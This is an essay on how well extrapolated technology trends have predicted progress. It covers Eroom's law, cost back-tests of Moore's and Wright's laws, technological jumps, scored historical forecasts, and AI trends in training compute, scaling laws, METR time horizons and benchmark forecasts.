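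WIMPs have no such limit. Theorists first considered WIMPs that interact through the Z boson. After early detectors ruled those out, theorists moved on to versions with smaller cross-sections. Talks at the 2025 conference that Crnogorčević summarises covered dark matter candidates spanning ninety orders of magnitude in mass, and the main sessions spent more time on alternatives than on ordinary WIMPs.

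Suppose that WIMPs exist and that their cross-section is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 20 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold improvement in the limit has a 5% chance of bringing the discovery, and at the historical pace takes five years. A forecaster could predict the limit for 2035 quite accurately and still know very little about when anyone will find a WIMP. By contrast, physicists knew both the number of solar neutrinos arriving and their cross-section, and the same detectors began to register them at about the sensitivity the theory required.

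### Eroom's law

Drug research has no formula that connects better instruments to new medicines. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

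Over the same decades, the tools improved greatly. Scannell and his colleagues estimated that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and that testing a collection of compounds against a protein had become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Sequencing improved even faster.

They gave four explanations. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to compete with all the earlier successes, many of which are now cheap. The second is that regulators have grown more cautious, because each safety scandal leads to stricter rules that are rarely relaxed afterwards. The third is that companies tend to spend heavily on research, adding staff and projects in the hope of beating competitors. The last is that companies overestimated how much basic biology and large-scale screening would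 raise the odds of a molecule working in patients.

Scannell has since concentrated on that last problem. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes his focus as predictive validity, meaning how well a laboratory test or animal model predicts what happens in people. A simple model shows why it matters so much. Suppose a company screens N molecules and picks the one with the best score, and that the correlation between scores and real benefit is r. If both follow bell curves, the expected benefit of the chosen molecule is

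benefit = r · M(N)

where M(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. M is 3.85 for 10,000 molecules and 4.86 for a million, so screening 100 times as many molecules raises the expected benefit by only 26%. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 does almost as much. If a faster screening method is slightly less like a real patient, the company can lose more from the drop in r than it gains from the larger N.

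Not everyone accepted the four explanations as complete. Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, points out that companies had shifted towards diseases with no good treatment, where projects fail more often, so part of the decline came from attempting harder problems. The measure also counts every approved drug equally, whether it cures a disease or slightly improves on an existing pill.

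The decline in new drugs approved per dollar levelled off around 2010, before the 2012 paper named the trend. By then, a new drug cost over $2 billion, including the cost of failures. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* jokingly extended the trend to 2329, when developing one drug would cost more than the whole world's output. The US regulator approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018, and in 2020 Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported a modest recovery in approvals per dollar. They credited better information about which proteins to target, more work on rare diseases and narrowly defined cancers, and regulators who accepted smaller trials for serious conditions.

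Cheap sequencing probably contributed to the first two, although it was slow to affect medicine. Researchers have found that past drug programmes were at least twice as likely to end in approval if human genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease.

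## Back-tests of trend extrapolation across many technologies

The well-known trends, such as the Livingston plot, Stevenson's law and Eroom's law, are mostly the ones that lasted, so a list of them makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is.

Suppose 200 metrics start on exponential trends, and each trend has a 4% chance of breaking in any year. After 30 years, about 59 of the trends will be unbroken. Someone who then writes a book about long-running trends will choose from those 59, so every chart in the book will show 30 years of steady progress. But each of those trends still has a 4% chance of breaking each year, and only about 26 of them will last another 20 years.

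Back-tests remove part of this bias when they cover every technology in a database, because trends that broke after the forecast date count against the method. The database can still be selective, because it includes only technologies whose cost or performance somebody recorded for years.

### Time or production

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested rival formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. They used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both unit cost and production, as long as the unit stayed the same. The longest series ran for 39 years.

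The two main rivals were generalised versions of Moore's law and Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936:

Moore: c = B · e^(−gt)

Wright: c = B · x^(−w)

Here c is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time, x is the total number of units ever made, and B, g and w are constants to fit. Under Moore's law the cost falls by the same percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced, while under Wright's law it falls by the same percentage every time total production doubles. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A third formula, from C. Goddard, uses the number of units made that year, so cost depends only on economies of scale. The other three formulas are two combinations of these and a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag.

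For each technology and each possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast all the later years. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost, so a forecast three times too high counted the same for beer as for transistors.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law did somewhat worse at long horizons, but the difference was only on the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's formula did worse at short horizons. The combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is a typical result of fitting too many constants to a short series. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

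Moore's and Wright's laws did almost equally well because production of nearly everything in the database grew exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(ht), Wright's formula becomes Moore's with g = w · h, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Telling the two laws apart would require products whose output stalled or suddenly surged, and the database had too few of them.

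The test by Nagy and colleagues also gave Wright's law an advantage, because it forecast cost at a given level of production, which a real forecaster would have to predict first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested 51 products with a different statistical model and likewise assumed that future production was known. The two laws again performed similarly. An earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law vastly superior, but it measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years. Lafond and colleagues also cite evidence that some technologies improved a great deal before commercial production began, which Wright's law doesn't explain. For an instrument that exists in only a few copies, such as a giant telescope, time is usually the only variable with enough data to fit.

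### How large an error to expect

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong a trend line is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this and checked it against 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a falling cost, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Forecasting from a fitted line assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year, whereas in a random walk progress continues from wherever the bad year left it. The random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest value and continues at the average past rate, which depends only on the first and last values in the data.

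If the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

E² = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated rate, which adds to the forecast error every year. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the data. At longer horizons the second term is larger, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon instead of its square root. Estimating K from the data also multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5 but only 1.07 when m is 33.

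To get as many tests as possible, Farmer and Lafond made each forecast from only five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. They added a parameter θ for this tendency:

E² = K²/(1 + θ²) · [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) · (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

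With θ = 0.63 the formula matched the real errors at nearly every horizon, but Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match them. Estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25, which gives errors that are too small. The back-test is therefore better evidence for how the error varies with τ and m than for its overall size. In more independent checks, forecasts improved as m rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as the formula implied, and removing half of the technologies at random hardly changed the pattern. For horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

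### A worked example

Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to solar panels. The price had fallen by about 10% a year (μ = −0.10) over 33 years (m = 33), to $0.82 per watt in 2013, with K = 0.15. Extending the trend by 17 years gives $0.15 per watt in 2030. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 1.03 in log price, so a band of two standard deviations, a factor of 7.9 each way, runs from about $0.02 to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

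The next table uses the same μ and K to compare a forecaster who has all 33 years of data with one who has only ten. The last two columns give the factor by which the price could be above or below the forecast, at two standard deviations.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in price | Band with 33 years of data | Band with 10 years of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 4.3 | 5.9 |
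| 20 | 7.4-fold | 10 | 23 |
| 40 | 55-fold | 47 | 300 |

At five years the extra data makes little difference. At 20 years, twice the length of the shorter series, the second forecaster's band is more than twice as wide as the first's, and at 40 years it is six times as wide. These figures leave out the extra width needed because K is estimated from only ten points. With so short a series, the band includes the possibility that the price hasn't fallen at all, at any forecast horizon.

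With 33 years of data, one standard deviation in a 20-year cost forecast is a factor of 3.2, which is about 12 years of progress at 10% a year. A price that the trend line puts 20 years away could easily be reached a decade early or late.

Faster trends have the same problem. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement, so faster technologies were also noisier. In a typical series, one year's random shock was nearly as large as the average yearly progress. For a given horizon and length of data, the error measured in years of progress is therefore similar for fast and slow technologies. A fast trend does reach a given target sooner, which shortens the horizon.

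DNA sequencing is the only scientific instrument in the sample, and it had both the fastest improvement (μ = −0.84) and the largest shocks (K = 0.83). Its data ended in 2013, when a genome cost about $5,000. Extending the trend to May 2022 gives about $4, more than 100 times below the actual cost. For a forecast that far ahead based on 12 yearly changes, the formula gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 70, so an error of this size is unremarkable. However, a forecast with such a wide error band is of little use for planning a laboratory.

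Farmer and Lafond's sample also has a selection problem. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They judged this from each complete series, including the years their back-tests then forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have excluded those technologies, and the same filter could have removed any technology that improved for a while and then reversed.

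Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy production, without an error estimate, and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. One year before that date, its share is far smaller. They had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

### Sudden jumps

The random walk assumes shocks of ordinary size, so it leaves little room for a sudden leap. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends across 21 areas of technology for such leaps, to provide a baseline for judging whether AI might make one.

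They measured each jump in years. For an exponential trend with doubling time T, this comes to

J = T · log2(N_new/N_old) − (t_new − t_old)

The size of a jump is the time the old trend would have taken to get from the last record to the new one, minus the time it actually took. Suppose a metric doubles every five years and a new machine beats a ten-year-old record by a factor of 16. That is four doublings, or 20 years of progress in ten, so the jump is ten years. The researchers called jumps of at least ten years substantial and jumps of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new value to stand out clearly.

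Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and these affected 12 trends. Such jumps occurred on average once per thousand years of each trend, which would make the chance of one during a 20-year forecast about 2%.

The researchers call their results a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because they looked for trends likely to contain them. They started from suspected breakthroughs, such as the cotton gin, nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and then found metrics to match, so an ordinary trend should have fewer jumps. But the 2% yearly rate averages over centuries with few records, when a jump could easily go unnoticed, so it may be too low for a modern metric with good data.

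Measuring in years also makes jumps look much larger when earlier progress was slow. The 16-fold improvement in the example above would count as about 190 years of progress if the metric doubled every 48 years, as telescope diameter does. The Eiffel Tower counts as a jump of about 10,000 years in the record height of structures, largely because that record had barely moved since the pyramids.

The number and size of the jumps also depend on the choice of curve. British Royal Navy warships made 11 jumps in tonnage between 1637 and 1876 if the earlier trend was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, meaning that its percentage growth rate kept rising. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Missing data can also produce false jumps. Two early cotton gins appear to be more than a thousand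 years ahead of their time, but the researchers think this could simply reflect how little anyone knows about earlier gins. They judged robustness subjectively and expected their data to contain many minor errors.

Jumps were most common in metrics that describe one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Thirteen of the 16 trends of this kind had a substantial jump, compared with two of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. A builder with enough money can make one enormous ship, but has more trouble making a product that is suddenly much better at everything its users need. Basic physical quantities, the group closest to scientific instruments, had jumps in four of eight trends, though particle accelerators had none.

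A jump can also mark the start of a faster trend. The highest known temperature at which a material superconducts, or carries current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of 1986 and 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who assumed a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate would have made forecasts that were too low for years.

### Forecasts scored by method

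Other back-tests start from published predictions, most of which concern events rather than values on a curve. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The panel in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) judged fewer than half of these predictions good and timely. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) puts the share that came true at about 45%, while Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95%. Predictions about computers and communication did better, with Albright's panel judging about 80% of them correct. Albright credited this to the steady trends behind those fields.

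Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts that relied on experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods best predicted when events would happen.

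In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, one of the team, then scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins drew 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s, and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1970 for 1990 could happen between 1984 and 1996. Overall, 35% succeeded.

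| Method | Forecasts checked | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Trend analysis was three times as accurate as expert opinion, but the gap may reflect differences between the documents more than between the methods. The trend forecasts came from only three documents. In the NASA document, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, compared with 19 of 52, or 37%, in the other two, which is about the same as the models. The expert forecasts all came from a 1964 RAND study, and many were worded too vaguely to score easily.

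Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no effect of the forecast horizon on the success rate, which was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. This is partly because the scoring rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast but nine years in a thirty-year one. If errors grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, as Farmer and Lafond's formula implies for long horizons, the success rate under such a rule will be flat.

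Muehlhauser commissioned this study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and was disappointed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he complains that most old forecasts are too vague to score, give no probabilities, and have no simple baseline forecast for comparison. A forecaster can get a high success rate by predicting only easy things. Fye and Mullins both compared their results with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their models of a random guess convincing.

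Japan has the longest record of expert forecasts. Its government has asked panels of experts about future technology every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The assessors didn't compare the predicted dates with the real ones, because the exact year was often hard to establish. Individual topics suggest that the dates were much less accurate. Experts in the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock from adult cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Experts usually expected a way to stop cancer from spreading in 15 to 20 years, and the expected date moved later with every survey.

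Some collections of forecasts score better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about weapons in 2020. That figure comes from experts' ratings of the forecasts' accuracy, so it isn't comparable with Mullins's success rates. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* calls the annual breakthrough picks of MIT's *Technology Review* poor forecasts. It recommends watching technologies that are already improving quickly, such as electronic components, instead of new scientific results.

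### What the samples contain

Most of the products in the cost databases are sold in large quantities. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, such as PVC, ammonia and aluminium, and many of those data series come from a book published in 1972. Costs typically fell by 2 to 12% a year, and only transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing improved faster. There is therefore little evidence for the error formula at the rates of improvement seen in the fastest instruments.

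Mass production also spreads risk across many factories and buyers, whereas a single cancellation, such as that of the SSC, can leave an accelerator record flat for decades. Farmer and Lafond estimated their random shocks mostly from chemicals, so those shocks are unlikely to include many interruptions that long.

The cost back-tests also score only forecasts of a metric's value. The forecasts that Mullins and the Japanese assessors scored include milestones, but few of them came from extending an instrument's trend. Neither group of studies tests whether reaching a forecast value led to the discovery or use that people expected from it.

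## How extrapolations of AI trends have fared so far

Few technologies in the cost databases improved as fast as AI does, so past extrapolations of AI trends are worth checking, although the record is short. Researchers first published a doubling time for training compute in 2018, and METR first published one for time horizons in 2025.

### Training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable machine-learning systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled every 21 months until 2010, close to Moore's law, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, as researchers took up deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies also began training a few systems on 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute for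 these larger systems doubled every 9.9 months, but there were only 16 of them, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they chose them by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards.

Earlier analyses of parts of the same history had found very different growth rates. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months across 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had since stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the arrival of very large systems. Amodei and Hernandez's trend line ran from ordinary models to the first of these systems, which made it too steep, while Lyzhov compared two of them released three years apart.

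The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI released the model in July 2025. The table extends each rate, and a projection that Epoch AI made in 2022, to that month.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Starting point | Expected for mid-2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3 × 10^31 | 70,000 times too high |
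| Lyzhov, 2021 | over 2 years | GPT-3, 2020 | under 2 × 10^24 | about 280 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large systems | 9.9 months | end of their line, early 2022 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 35 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | about 6 months at first | fitted to all data | 8 × 10^25 | 6 times too low |

Amodei and Hernandez measured the growth rate of training compute but did not forecast it. Others extrapolated the trend, including Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, who concluded in 2022 that cost, chip supply and engineering would soon end it and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months, but it kept growing fivefold a year.

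Epoch AI's projection, made three years ahead, came closest. It was too low by a factor of six, or about 14 months of growth at the current pace. Grok 4 was still well above the top of the projected range for 2025, 1.4 × 10^26.

That projection also reached much further ahead. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated how much compute it might take to train an AI that would transform the economy. Most of her six estimates came from comparisons with the human brain, and the median was about 2 × 10^34 operations. Epoch AI asked when training runs would pass it. A six-month doubling time can't last for decades, so the projection lets the growth rate g slide from the fast rate to the older, slower one:

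g(t) = g_fast^w(t) · g_slow^(1 − w(t))

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0, at a rate that depends on when the fast trend is assumed to give way. Epoch AI considered 8, 12 and 18 years from 2022 and gave the shortest a weight of 75%. Projected compute then passed Cotra's median around August 2046, with a range from 2039 to 2060. If growth instead continued at fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, compute would pass the median in 2036. But training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so a run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost about $90 trillion by then, most of the world's present yearly output. Growth therefore has to slow before 2036, and the projected date depends largely on when it is assumed to slow.

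The threshold is also an amount of training compute, not a milestone, and nobody knows whether an AI trained with that much would transform the economy or whether a much smaller run would be enough. Epoch AI's projection leaves out better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute.

### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Spending per training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, and together the two increases (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2) account for the whole fivefold yearly growth in compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its findings, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

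Chip production is growing more slowly than the leading companies' demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. If their compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that share doubles every year and reaches 100% in about 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* similarly argues that within a few years these companies could grow only as fast as chip production, unless investment that is already near $1 trillion a year speeds up.

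Constructing data centres and supplying them with electricity also takes time. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes around two years to build. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 in Memphis holds it with the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If that pace continued from November 2026, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, so another site would have to reach 6 million for the trend to hold.

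Training time has also grown 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, companies would reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Companies publish so little about their training runs that it has become hard to tell whether the trend in training compute still holds. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in February 2026 that no leading company had trained a model on substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, though they stressed their uncertainty. If they were right, the record for training compute had barely risen during a year in which AI systems improved faster than before.

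### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's error falls with training compute. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the fragment that actually followed, averaged over many texts. They found approximately

L(C) = (k / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and k is a constant. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%. Relationships of this kind held over several orders of magnitude, which made it possible to test small models and extrapolate to large ones.

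Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend extra compute. Given ten times as much, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and got a different answer. Their formula is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. Compute is about 6 · N · D. The floor is 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. By this formula, size and data should grow about equally, so that ten times the compute means 3.2 times as much of each.

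DeepMind tested the new recipe on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments, using about the same compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, which puts Chinchilla almost a fifth closer to the lowest loss the formula allows. Chinchilla also beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on a broad test of knowledge. The 2020 law had described the models it was based on, but following it had wasted compute.

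Extrapolating scaling curves has worked well for predicting a model's loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained on at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Predicting what a model would be able to do was harder. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right about half the time, while the full version, with 175 billion, almost always did, even though the loss fell smoothly between the two.

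Such jumps occur partly because many tasks require getting several steps in a row right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a k-step task with probability p^k, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 on a ten-step task raises the success rate from 0.1% to 35%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the apparent suddenness comes from scoring answers as either right or wrong, and that it often disappears under a score that gives partial credit. To use this to predict when a model will pass an exam, forecasters need to know in advance how the steps combine and how p depends on the loss, and they usually know neither.

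Developers then found other uses of compute to scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that reached a correct answer. Performance improved with more compute for this training and for answering, known as inference, but scaling laws for loss on ordinary text don't describe either of these improvements.

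Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, versus 6 for models without reasoning. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have predicted less than half of the actual gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same speed-up in several measures but cautions that most of them cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

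### The time horizon and its refits

METR's curve of success against task length has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose that horizon is five hours and the agent's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 75 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the headline 50% figure. The 80% horizon is also a better guide to the work one can hand over without checking.

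The curve also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of the same length. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been released that February and had a horizon of about an hour. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to a summary of METR's work, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The table shows the horizons that different doubling times would have predicted for that date, starting from one hour.

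| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Expected horizon, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | METR, all models since 2019 | 3.4 hours |
| about 4 months | faster recent pace noted in METR's 2025 report | 7 hours |
| 131 days | METR's January 2026 refit, models since 2023 | 6 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 refit, models since 2024 | 15 hours |

The headline trend's prediction for Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of 3.5, so the model arrived almost a year ahead of the trend. METR had noted in 2025 that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months, but it had only six models as evidence. The 89-day doubling time comes closest, but this is a weak test because METR fitted it to models released up to the end of 2025.

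One of METR's own staff also underestimated progress. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, they calculate that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and write that the software engineering forecasts they had made only a month earlier "already feel much too conservative".

Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow again that year or the next. Companies had started by spending very little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending many times without raising their total budget much. Once it makes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the total. The reasoning is sound, but the time-horizon data can't yet confirm the slowdown, because METR's measurements became unreliable around the time it should appear.

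### Objections to the time horizon

Much of the criticism concerns the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. This raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Because early models moved down and recent ones up, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though no model had changed. METR replied that the new estimates mostly lay within the old margins of error, that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for picking them.

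The collection is also limited to software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its tasks have clear goals that a computer can score. METR acknowledges this and expects horizons for other economically useful work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Its follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels.

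The human times are another weak point. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of contractors who finished a task, which leaves out those who gave up. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. METR thinks its figures are too long if anything, because contractors know less about a task than somebody who does such work every day. If every time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the trend line shifts by one doubling without changing its slope. But if the estimates for the longest tasks are less accurate than the other times, the slope is wrong as well, and the horizons of recent models depend most on those tasks.

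The highest estimates are the least certain. With the old set of tasks, the upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and the new tasks cut that to 2.3 times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about figures above 16 hours. Metavert found no later update when it read METR's data in October. The best-known AI trend line therefore had no new points for at least five months, while companies released several stronger models.

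The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose own model once relied on time horizons, has a more basic objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagree about whether the doubling time should keep shrinking, and the two views lead to very different dates.

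At least one dated forecast based on METR's data is still open, namely that some time between 2027 and 2031 AI should be able to handle tasks that take an expert a month. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's time horizon. AI would reach that length in January 2027 at the 89-day doubling rate and in early 2028 at the 196-day rate. To test the forecast, METR would need many month-long tasks, and it had few that took even eight hours.

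### Mathematics and coding

Forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best models then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had forecast.

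In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2.3%, and AI experts and other specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. A year later AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% at the 2026 contest. AI had by then gone beyond school problems. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. No smooth trend led to any of these results, so the forecasters had relied mostly on judgement.

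Forecasts of coding tests, by contrast, were too high. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in open-source software, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the project's automatic tests. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, forecast that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best was 81%. Yet over the same months METR's time horizon rose faster than its long-run trend, so AI progress in 2025 looked slow or fast depending on the measure.

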